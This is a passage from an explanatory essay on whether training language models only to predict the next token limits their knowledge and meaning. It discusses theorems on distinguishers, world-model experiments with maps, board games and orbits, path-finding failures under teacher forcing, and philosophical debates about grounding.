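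This result can be used without having a distinguisher. Suppose a network has the lowest possible loss for its size, and the best slightly larger network lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k. Then no distinguisher within the theorem's limits on size and running time can have an advantage above ε, because such a distinguisher would have made a larger improvement possible. The theorem's procedure is to choose a network size at random from a large enough range, minimise the loss at that size and at the next size up, and keep the smaller network if the gain is below ε²/4k. Trying two sizes is enough with a probability of at least 90%.

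The size of the resulting network grows only as a polynomial in k, 1/ε and the size of the distinguishers, and doesn't depend on the length of the documents. So for large k the network can't store a continuation for every possible context, since the number of contexts grows exponentially. It has to compute continuations in some more compact way.

The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss for each size, which gradient descent may not do. It uses the average loss over the whole training distribution, but developers have only a sample of that distribution. The result applies to recurrent networks, whereas most current language models are transformers, and it does not cover distinguishers that are larger or slower than the limit or that need to see more than k tokens. The advantage is averaged over real documents, so a model can do badly on rare kinds of text and still meet the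 guarantee.

The guarantee also applies only to the training distribution, not to the world. In the earlier example, forum posts named Sydney as the capital of Australia 55% of the time. A model that matches them makes the same error equally often. A distinguisher that looks for this error therefore flags real posts and the model's posts at the same rate, so its advantage is zero.

### Why small differences in loss matter

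Cao and Vempala's theorem shows what minimising the loss implies, but their procedure isn't a practical recipe because its stopping rule is extremely strict. To rule out an advantage above 0.1 over 100 tokens, the possible gain from a slightly larger network must be below 0.000025 nats per token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a network that gives every token the same probability has a loss of about 11.5 nats. That loss could fall by 0.000025 nats about 460,000 times before reaching zero, and the procedure draws its network size from a range ten times that long.

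Cao and Vempala also give a bound based on the excess loss, meaning the part of a model's loss above the entropy of the text. For any distinguisher that looks at k tokens,

advantage ≤ √( k/2 × excess loss per token )

With an excess of 0.02 nats per token, a distinguisher that sees one token has an advantage of at most 0.1, and one that sees 50 tokens has an advantage of at most 0.71. Lowering the 50-token limit to 0.1 would require reducing the excess to 0.0004 nats per token.

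The bound gets weaker over longer stretches because a model can be nearly perfect on most tokens and bad at the few that matter. Suppose every document is a calculation of 50 tokens that ends in a one-token answer, and a model predicts the first 49 tokens perfectly but gives the right answer a probability of 37%. Its loss on the answer is 1 nat, so its average loss per token is only 0.02 nats higher than that of a perfect model, which would get every answer right instead of about one in three. In the fever example, learning that people who work with bats tend to develop a fever lowers the loss on one word by 0.29 nats, which is 0.0003 nats per token in a case history of 1,000 tokens.

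Developers therefore can't dismiss a small improvement in loss as trivial. They also can't tell how far a model's loss is from the minimum, because nobody knows the exact entropy of human text.

A difference in loss can also have little effect on ability. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained on twenty years of neuroscience papers with models of the same sizes trained on the same papers written backwards. The backward models had a consistently higher loss, but both did about equally well on BrainBench, a test on the results of neuroscience studies.

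### Easy to write, hard to predict

An ideal predictor would have the same total loss whether it predicted a text from the first token to the last or from the last to the first, because the chain rule works in both directions. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) reports a small but very consistent difference in loss between the two directions in real models, across languages and model sizes. It attributes the difference partly to the amount of computation that each direction needs.

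The earlier example of prime factors shows how large such a difference can get. A model could predict the product by multiplication if the sentence gave the factors first, but in the usual order it has to factor the product. The product completely determines the factors, so the entropy of the answer is zero and an ideal predictor would have no loss on it.

Cao and Vempala assume, as is standard in cryptography, that no efficient method of factoring large numbers exists. They prove that, if so, the output of any efficient left-to-right model differs almost completely from the true sentences once the numbers are long enough. But checking an answer is easy, since a program can multiply the factors and test whether they are prime.

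So an efficient distinguisher can expose the flaw, and by the theorem a network of modest size could remove it. But the network in the proof would take too long to run, because it tries every possible continuation of k tokens. With ten possible tokens and a k of 100, there are 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Yudkowsky uses products of primes and hashes for a similar purpose. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text but very hard to turn back into it. He accepts that GPT models won't predict such things for large numbers. The examples support his claim that prediction can be harder than writing, but they also show that the loss can reward abilities that no practical model could have.

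### The third premise

The critics' third premise was that a learner acquires only what its objective scores. The next-token loss has no separate score for arithmetic, medicine or logic. But a model can't bring its loss close enough to the minimum on text full of sums, case histories and arguments unless its predictions reflect the answers to sums, how diseases progress and which conclusions follow. If "what its objective scores" means only the match between probabilities and text, the premise is false for such a model, because it would have acquired a good deal else.

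The critics could reply that the loss indirectly scores everything that helps to lower it. This makes their premise much more plausible, but it no longer supports their conclusion, because it allows a model to acquire any knowledge that makes text more predictable. It excludes only knowledge that would not help predict any text. The critics can also argue that real training stops too far from the minimum loss for any of this to apply, and theorems about ideal models cannot refute that objection.

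## When a low loss does not bring the knowledge

Researchers study what real models learn from prediction by using small worlds with fully known rules, such as a board game, a street grid or a planet's orbit. If a model predicts well without learning the rules, the cause may be the objective, but it may also be the data, the architecture or the way the software splits the data into tokens.

### Legal moves without a map

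The first tests of this kind used board games. Toshniwal and colleagues trained models on the moves of chess games, Li and colleagues did the same with Othello, and both groups checked how often a model's top prediction was a legal move. Li's group also used probes, which are small separate predictors, here trained to predict the state of the board from a network's internal activity.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show how weak the evidence from legal moves can be. They prove that a model has recovered all the rules of such a world if it allows exactly the right next tokens in every situation. But a model can choose legal moves almost every time without knowing anything about the game. In their example, two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. The only illegal move is choosing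 a full column. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Their own tests compare whole continuations. If two taxi routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, the same turns can follow, so a model with a sound map should treat them alike. If they end at different corners, some series of turns must be possible after one route but not the other. The group applied both tests to the taxi models, which had learned from routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random walks.

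| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The last column shows results when the software replaced one in ten of the model's turns with a random legal turn. Without detours, all three models found valid routes at least 96% of the time. Probes could also read the current intersection from each model's activity in more than 90% of cases, so a successful probe doesn't prove that a model has a coherent map either.

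Even the random-walk model implied streets that ran in impossible directions. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the map they reconstructed was much closer to the real one, so the impossible streets weren't just occasional slips in an otherwise good map.

The training data explain most of the difference between the rows, since all three models had the same objective and the same basic design. A model trained only on sensible routes is never penalized for mistakes about turns that no sensible route takes. The random-walk model had far more training text, but amount alone is a poor explanation, because the traffic routes had 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest routes and helped very little. The pattern was the same in Othello. A model trained on random legal games did well on both tests and still played almost perfectly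 after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

Some of the remaining error came from stopping training too early. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary next-token model scored 0.65 for treating routes to the same place alike, up from 0.50. With detours on 75% of turns, it completed 85% of its routes, up from 74%.

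They then added an objective called next-latent prediction, which trains the network to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next token. This raised the two scores to 0.71 and 95%. Teoh and colleagues argue that training puts little pressure on an ordinary transformer to form a compact summary of where it is, because it can look back at every earlier token. On this account, the extra objective helps by encouraging such a summary. But another method in the comparison, which predicts several future tokens jointly, lowered the first score to 0.32, so not every extra objective helps.

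### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict the planets' positions before Newton explained them with a law of force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would get from the first achievement to the second. They trained a model of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of positions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average.)

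Next they trained the model further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A model that already represented Newtonian mechanics should learn this easily, since the force follows from the masses and the distance. The model's predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which doesn't include distance. The program found the correct law every time from the predictions of a learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

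A similar test with Othello suggests that such models keep track of the legal next moves better than the full board. When the group trained the models further to output the board, the boards were often wrong, but a wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. In a broader test, all five network designs tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal. The objective is a plausible cause, because only the next move affects the loss at each step. But two such positions can allow different moves later, so a model must eventually tell them apart to predict the whole game. A transformer can put this off by rereading the game. Recurrent networks can't reread it and showed the same tendency, so rereading can't be the whole explanation.

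Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the orbital failure to the way positions were turned into tokens. The original software divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token with a random starting vector, so neighbouring positions started out no more related than distant ones. Even after training, the token vectors gave only a rough map of space, with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on the square of the distance. In their experiments, longer vectors hardly helped, but reducing the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

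They then gave a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers, scored it on squared distance, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that it learned to recover from errors. What the model learned depended on how many earlier positions it could use. With 100, probes could decode the shape of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), but the force only roughly (0.9). With two, they could decode the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse only roughly.

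The transformer could learn either Kepler's account or Newton's. The Keplerian model made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from only two. The training objective did not favour Newton's account. But the ellipse is a real regularity, so a model that has found it knows something true about orbits.

This reply does more to explain the original result than to overturn it. Liu and colleagues used one planet at a time and a single time step, and they used probes to read forces from the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how a model handled a new task. Liu and colleagues only speculate about whether the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations.

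### The same picture from different networks

Two networks can behave identically on every possible input and still differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Each neuron also responds to every pixel, so its responses also form a picture.

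Kumar and colleagues compare two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and software bred new networks from their choices. Gradient descent trained the other to reproduce the skull. The bred network builds the skull from a few parts with clear roles, such as a neuron for left-right symmetry. The trained network has what the researchers call a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because several unconnected pieces handle one concept, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect one another. In an entangled image network, changing one weight might alter both a person's hair colour and the leaves in the background.

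The two skull networks produce the same outputs, so no loss computed from outputs can distinguish them. Their internal differences matter when somebody tries to change them. Varying the weights of the bred networks changed meaningful features of a picture much more cleanly than varying those of their counterparts. If a language model had separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, a better method learned for the first wouldn't carry over to the second.

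That last case is a hypothesis, and the experiment used networks very different from language models. Kumar and colleagues suspect that training toward a single fixed target is the main cause, and expect that evolution would produce a similarly untidy network if given such a target. If they are right, that would support the critics' worry about single objectives. But the bred network also started small and gained neurons over many generations, and nobody had set out to make a skull. Although the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered, it shows that a network can get the output exactly right without being tidy inside, so larger language models with lower losses may not be tidier.

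### Teacher forcing

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the true tokens before it, even if it would have guessed those tokens wrongly. This is called teacher forcing. When the model later writes by itself, it can continue only from its own output.

A common criticism of next-token prediction is that errors accumulate as the model generates text. With a 1% chance of error on each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out that this is a problem with how the model is used. The model may still have learned to predict each token accurately, and a program that checks for errors and backtracks could make good use of it. They looked for a task on which teacher forcing prevents the model from learning to do so.

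Their task is to find a path. Several arms lead out from a central node, and every node has a number. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal. For example:

- Connections: 20→14, 7→3, 5→20, 3→12, 7→5, 12→9
- Start: 7
- Goal: 14

The right answer is 7, 5, 20, 14. The easy way to find it is to work backwards, because only 20 leads to 14, only 5 leads to 20, and only 7 leads to 5.

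Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict most of the answer. When the model has to predict the third number, it has already received the true second number, 5. Only one connection leaves 5, so the model can copy 20 from the list. It can find 14 the same way. Neither step requires knowing the goal, and a network learns this kind of copying quickly.

The only hard token is the first step, where the model must choose between 3 and 5. Once the model has learned to copy the rest, only the loss on this token can still train it to work backwards. Partial progress does not lower that loss, because a network that traces one step back correctly and gets the next one wrong ends up at the wrong node and does no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that finding the right method then takes exponential time. If a path has five steps and the network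 could try ten operations at each, only one of the 100,000 combinations lowers the loss.

The researchers trained a small GPT-style model, the larger pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different design, on 200,000 graphs. All three eventually fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. The models had learned to follow an arm but not to choose the right one. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) stresses that the failure occurs even with two short arms.

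The objective does reward the right method here. Working backwards would reduce the loss to zero, while choosing randomly between two arms gives an average loss of at least 0.69 nats. But training doesn't find that method. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective, and notes that it persists with sufficient data. Model size and architecture don't explain it either, given that GPT-2 Large and Mamba both failed.

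But the same objective works if the answer is written backwards. The model then starts at the goal and has to find one connection at a time, and Bachmann and Nagarajan found that even models trained from scratch could learn this. A language model that writes out its reasoning could list the path backwards and then reverse it. The failure therefore depends on the combination of the objective and the order of the text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with stories, where an author plans a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but they did not test this.

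### Predicting further ahead

If the true earlier tokens let a model predict the next one by a shortcut, one remedy is to hide them. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier part of the answer with meaningless filler, so the model had to predict the entire path from the graph. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training examples, probably because without the shortcut they had nothing easy to learn.

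Multi-token prediction is less drastic. The network keeps its usual output and adds others that predict tokens further ahead, without receiving the tokens in between. In the example, the network might have to predict 20 before it has received 5. Copying is then harder because it takes two lookups instead of one.

Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, propose future summary prediction, which uses one extra output to describe everything that comes later. In the simplest version, this output predicts which tokens will occur in the rest of the text, in any order. Their results for graphs with two arms show why the distance matters:

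| Training objective | Correct paths, length 6 | Correct paths, length 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Next token only | 45% | 45% |
| One extra token ahead | 66% | 48% |
| Four extra tokens ahead | 97% | 48% |
| Summary of all later tokens | 100% | 100% |

The summary restores the partial credit that teacher forcing removes. At the start of the path, the network has to predict all the nodes to come. Finding the node just before the goal requires one step back from the goal, finding the node before that requires two, and so on. The network can therefore learn the method one step at a time.

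In Teoh and colleagues' experiments, next-latent prediction also solved the task almost perfectly with up to seven arms. Rewarding whole answers can help with similar problems. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that adding reinforcement learning made a network much faster at learning to tell whether a string of 50 bits has an odd number of ones, a task where missing one bit also makes the answer wrong. Changing the objective clearly can remove this kind of failure, and a larger network doesn't seem necessary.

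### Joining two facts

Suppose a model has read that Ann's mother is Beth, and somewhere else that Beth was born in Cork. It can easily work out where Ann's mother was born if it writes down "Beth" first. Language models are much worse at this when they have to answer without writing anything down first.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, studied the problem in an invented world of 1,000 entities split into two separate halves. Their training text stated all 10,000 facts about both halves, in sentences like "Ann's mother is Beth." It also contained 10,000 two-step sentences about the first half only, like "Ann's mother's birthplace is Cork." They tested whether the model could complete two-step sentences about the second half, whose facts it had read only one at a time.

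Three models each got at most 1.2% of these right: an ordinary eight-layer transformer, a looped transformer that runs the same layers twice, and a model with a more elaborate loop. Training them only on the answers instead of on every token made no difference, so the next-token objective can't be the main cause of the failures.

Zhang and Chen attribute the ordinary transformer's failure to its architecture. It looks up Ann's mother in its earlier layers and Beth's birthplace in its later ones, so the later layers need a second copy of every fact. Nothing in the training text makes it store those copies for the second half of the world. Having twice as many parameters as the looped model didn't help. The data matter as well, because other groups have had success with looped transformers when the text contained about 7 or 13 two-step facts for every single-step fact. Here the text contained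 two for each single-step fact about the first half, and four weren't enough either.

They then built a looped model, Baton, that passes the intermediate answer ("Beth") from the first run through the layers to the second in the same form as an ordinary input token. When they trained one version only on answers, its accuracy on the new combinations reached 99% and stayed there. When they trained the same version on every token, as language models are trained, its accuracy rose to 78% on average and then fell to 49%.

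To find out why, they split the next-token loss into three parts:

loss = H + R + Δ

H is the entropy of the training set, which no model can affect. The other two parts are defined relative to a reference predictor whose predictions reflect the facts but treat all entities alike. After "Ann's mother's", it gives each of Beth's ten relations a probability of 10%. The training set may contain only two of these continuations, say "birthplace" and "employer", once each. R is how much a model would lower its training loss by copying such chance frequencies instead of predicting like the reference. Δ is the actual model's training loss minus the reference's, so it is zero if their predictions agree and −R if the model copies the training frequencies exactly. Copying therefore always gives a lower training loss than the reference, by 2.03 nats for each two-step sentence.

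The correction that the model receives for each token splits up in the same way. Suppose it gives "birthplace" a probability of 0.3 and "birthplace" is the word that occurs. The correction is 0.3 − 1, or −0.7, where a negative number means that training raises the probability. It is the sum of

- 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which pulls the model toward the reference
- 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, which pulls it toward the training frequencies
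- 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is noise from the word that happened to occur this time

In an invented world, researchers can remove these parts one by one. They first replaced the actual word with the training frequencies, which removed the noise. They then used the reference probabilities instead, which also removed the pull toward the training frequencies.

| What the model learns to predict before the answer | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
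|---|---:|---:|
| The word that occurred | 78% | 49% |
| Training frequencies | 93% | 73% |
| Reference probabilities | 93% | 58% |
| Nothing (answers only) | 99% | 99% |

Copying the accidents of the training set did not cause the decline. Removing the noise helped a good deal, but also removing the pull toward the training frequencies brought no further gain, and final accuracy was lower on average. Keeping the reference probabilities but no longer training the model on the words before the answer in two-step sentences stopped the decline. Final accuracy was then at least 99% in all six runs.

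So in this setting the objective causes the decline, even when its targets favour no entity over another. During the decline the model could still answer every question about a single fact and usually found the intermediate entity, but it lost the ability to get from that entity to the final answer. Zhang and Chen don't know how predicting the earlier words does this damage. Their models have a few million parameters and were trained on one kind of sentence, so it is unclear whether large language models lose anything in the same way.

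### Other objectives on ordinary text

So far, changing the training objective has made a modest difference on ordinary text. A better objective should make a large difference there too if next-token training regularly prevented language models from learning to plan.

Mahajan and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens with several objectives. A list of later tokens is a poor target for long documents because much of their later text is unpredictable. They therefore trained a second model to read text from right to left, and trained the main model to predict the second model's internal state, which mostly keeps what is relevant to the next token. Compared with next-token training, this raised scores from 71.8% to 76.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 47.8% to 54.1% on HumanEval+, a programming test. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics,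 next-token training scored slightly higher, 71.6% against 70.5%. The second model also roughly doubled the compute needed for training. The benefits were smaller and less consistent in 3-billion-parameter models.

Simple multi-token prediction also had mixed results. It improved the 8-billion-parameter model's programming scores but lowered both of its mathematics scores. Developers still use it, and Mahajan and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 as examples. For such models, the critics' first premise, that language models learn from one objective, is doubtful even in pretraining, although the software still adds the separate losses into one number.

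Next-latent prediction made even less difference on ordinary language. Teoh and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With next-latent prediction, the average score on a set of standard tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, while the next-token loss got slightly worse, from 2.35 to 2.39 nats. In ordinary text, unlike in the path task, the difficulty may rarely lie in a single token, or these tests may not require much planning. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, small models trained with next-latent prediction solved up to 59% of problems, compared with 33% for those trained on next-token prediction.

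## Whether predicting text can connect words to the world

Some critics think that even a perfect predictor of text would be missing something, because words are about things outside the text. One of their claims is that training a model to predict text can't make its words mean anything, which, if true, would be a limit of the objective. Their other claim is that text doesn't contain enough information about the world, whatever developers train a model to do with it. That would be a limit of the data rather than the objective, and developers could remove it by adding pictures, sounds or robots' movements while keeping the same kind of loss.

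### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define form as the marks, bytes or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, such as the wish to have a certain window opened. Text contains the expressions but not what speakers use them to communicate.

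In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the second person's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the first person describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages got that reply before. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words stand for. GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

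Part of the argument is a prediction that a system trained on form will eventually reveal its lack of understanding, because people constantly say new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This prediction has held up poorly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that current models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Cao and Vempala's theorem also shows that a good predictor does not need to memorise its replies.

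Bender and Koller give two further examples of tasks they think a model would fail because its training data lacks something it needs. In one, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub has to run a program. In the other, a model trained on English text and a separate set of photographs has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They accept that text paired with photographs could teach a model some meaning, and that even some text-only collections could, such as pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other.

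So Bender and Koller's argument is mostly about data. Their concession about labelled text also weakens the argument, because ordinary web pages contain many definitions, translations and questions with answers. They would reply that in a labelled collection, somebody has declared what the labels stand for. But if the labelled pairs appear as plain text, the network gets the same gradient with or without that declaration. Bender and Koller make a similar concession about Java, since GitHub also contains tests that specify a program's expected output. They add that only a learner equipped to recognise such tests could use them.

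Better performance might not change Bender and Koller's minds about meaning. Some translation systems learn from texts in two languages without seeing any translations. They write that if these systems became as good as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who takes the second view can't use test scores to decide whether a system understands, and needs a theory of meaning instead.

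### Words with a history

According to one theory, a speaker's words can have meaning even if the speaker knows little about what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which said that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke repeats this in a text message. His statement is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. Luke's word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anybody.

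On this view, the history of the word separates Luke from the ants. He got "Peano" from people who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano himself. This is a version of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The text that a language model learns from has the same kind of history. If so, Bender and Koller's premise that the model receives only form is incomplete, because the model receives words that people have already used to refer to things. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives the example of Aristotle, whom people today can talk about even though they are connected to him only through texts and testimony.

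It is less clear that a model can be a link in such a chain. Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, required that whoever learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, quotes this condition, and a model may have no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the stronger requirement that the speaker's beliefs pick out the right thing, since Luke intends to talk about whoever proved the theorem and ends up talking about Peano. But Luke presumably intends to use the name as others do, so his case doesn't show that a speaker can refer to something without that intention. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have a decisive argument that models' words refer.

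Stevan Harnad, who formulated the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990, objects that words can't all get their meaning from other words. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because the definitions are also in Chinese. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, accepts that people learn most words through other words, and reports that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the rest in a dictionary. But a person must connect those 1,000 to the world directly, by being able to recognise and handle the things they name. Blind people can learn about colour from descriptions because they understand enough of the other words through their own experience, whereas a model trained only on text has no such experience to start from.

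Harnad requires more than reference. Luke couldn't recognise Peano by sight either, but he knows from experience what a person is. A critic can therefore accept that a model's "apple" refers to apples and still deny that the word means anything to the model.

The dictionary comparison also understates how much information text contains. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 a few colour names and the three numbers that specify each colour on a screen. The model then produced good numbers for other colour names. It also learned to use direction words in small grids made of text characters, even when the researchers had rotated the grids. Apparently GPT-3 had learned from text how colours and directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to attach these relations to a new scale. Harnad could reply that the numbers and grids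 are still symbols. But if somebody connected a few of the model's words to real things, the model would already have much of the structure needed to connect the others.

### What an internal state is for

The arguments so far concern where words come from, but Coelho Mollo and Millière develop a theory in which the training objective itself matters. They ask whether the vectors inside a network, which are lists of numbers, can be about things in the world regardless of how users interpret the output, and they call this the vector grounding problem. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for an internal state to be about a thing. The state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

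The second condition explains how a state can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a theatre machine isn't a mistake. A frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has made a mistake, because the function of its visual system is to help it catch flies. The system has that function because catching flies helped earlier frogs survive. Training can play the role of evolution for a language model, because it keeps the internal states that improve the model's score.

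Language models meet the first condition through their training text, since the people who wrote it interacted with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how people can think about enriched uranium, though most have never encountered it. The second condition is harder to meet. If training kept a state only because it helped to predict words, that state's function may be only to predict words. In the earlier example, a model that predicts "Sydney" in a forum post about Australia's capital has often done exactly what training selected it to do, even though the resulting sentence is false.

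Preference training can connect a model's internal states to the world. When people rate answers partly for factual accuracy, training keeps states that help the model give accurate answers, and whether those states succeed depends on the facts. Answering "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia is then a failure, though the model doesn't have to be right every time. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness have a similar effect, because whether advice helps or hurts somebody depends on more than its wording. But raters reward what they believe, so a rater who thinks Sydney is the capital rewards the wrong answer. The argument therefore seems to need raters who are right often enough for accuracy to explain which states training keeps.

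They argue more tentatively that pretraining alone may be enough in some domains. Any situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their main example is the Othello model. When researchers changed a disk's owner in the model's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match. On this theory, however, what a model's states are about depends on exactly what training selected. The tests described earlier suggest that such models track the legal next moves better than the full board, so some of their states may be about moves rather than disks.

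Grindrod doubts that either pretraining or preference training gives internal states the right function. A model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words refer to nothing, and would probably do it well. This shows that success at prediction isn't enough for meaning, but predicting real text could still select states that track real things. Grindrod also finds it odd that preference training, a relatively marginal stage, could determine whether a model's words have meaning, when pretraining produces most of its abilities. That objection is reasonable against a theory of ability, but a short stage can matter a great deal on a theory of function. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that even a brief history of learning begins to create functions.

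Grindrod proposes that a model may be able to use words meaningfully without having meaningful internal states, because words already have meanings in a public language. On one version of this view, which comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a model can use existing names but can't help determine what they refer to.

### Pictures and robots

If meaning depends on function, more senses don't automatically help. The table gives Coelho Mollo and Millière's verdicts on several kinds of system.

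| System | What training rewards | Functions directed at the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model after pretraining only | Predicting the next token | Perhaps, in narrow domains |
| Language model after preference training | Answers that people prefer, partly for accuracy | Yes |
| CLIP | Matching images with their captions | Unlikely |
| SayCan, a language model that directs a robot | Nothing new, because the language model doesn't learn from the robot's successes | No more than the language model already had |
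| RT-2, a model trained to control a robot | Movements that carry out instructions | Plausibly |

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to separate the effect of sensory data from the effect of the training objective. A device records everything people see, hear and feel, along with every movement they make, and a model learns to predict these recordings. The model would have far more information about the world than a language model, and would probably talk more convincingly. But they think it would have the same problem as a model that predicts text, because it would still only be predicting a record of other people's experience. This is the clearest case in which the objective, rather than the data, would be the limit.

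Harnad thinks an independent robot able to recognise and handle things might mean what it says, but a system that only processes words never could. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that linking a word to a sensory representation leaves the same problem, because someone still has to explain what makes that representation about the world.

Suppose that a network's random starting values happened to be identical to the parameters of a fully trained model. The two networks would give identical answers to every question. Yet their theory has the strange consequence that the untrained network's internal states wouldn't be about anything, because it has no history of selection. If a model reached those same values through pretraining alone, whether its states have meaning would depend on whether pretraining can create the right functions.

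So even if next-token prediction can't supply meaning in this sense, that need not affect what the model can do. The two identical networks know the same things by the definition of knowledge used earlier. The critics would need a separate argument to show that a model without this kind of meaning also lacks some ability.

### Solving the problem or going around it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that language models don't solve the grounding problem but get around it, by using content that people have already connected to the world. They compare two routes from a question to a claim. A person consults texts and interprets them. Alternatively, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. The model's answer is sound if

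P(AI) ⊆ P(human)

where P(AI) is the set of claims a user would take from the answer, and P(human) is the set of claims an ideally informed person could draw from reliable texts. Anything outside the second set is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. A false claim that the reliable texts support is not one. People also have a direct route to the world through experience, and models have no counterpart to it.

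The disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière is partly about the word "grounding". Both sides agree that a text-trained model is connected to the world only through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as a real connection, because much human knowledge is secondhand too. Floridi and colleagues don't, because a person can at least sometimes go and look. Relying on what people have written may be enough for answering questions about chemistry or history. It works less well where people have written nothing, or have all made the same mistake, and the model can't check for itself. That weakness comes from the model's lack of access to the world, so it would remain if developers trained the model on text with a different objective.

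### Whether text contains enough

The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of the claim about data. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs, that builds an alternative to language models. He often compares a model's training text with what a child sees. Thirty trillion tokens come to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has received

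16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes alone, or about as much as the model. LeCun concludes that text can't be enough for human-level intelligence, because most of what people know about the physical world comes from watching it and acting in it, and very little of that gets written down.

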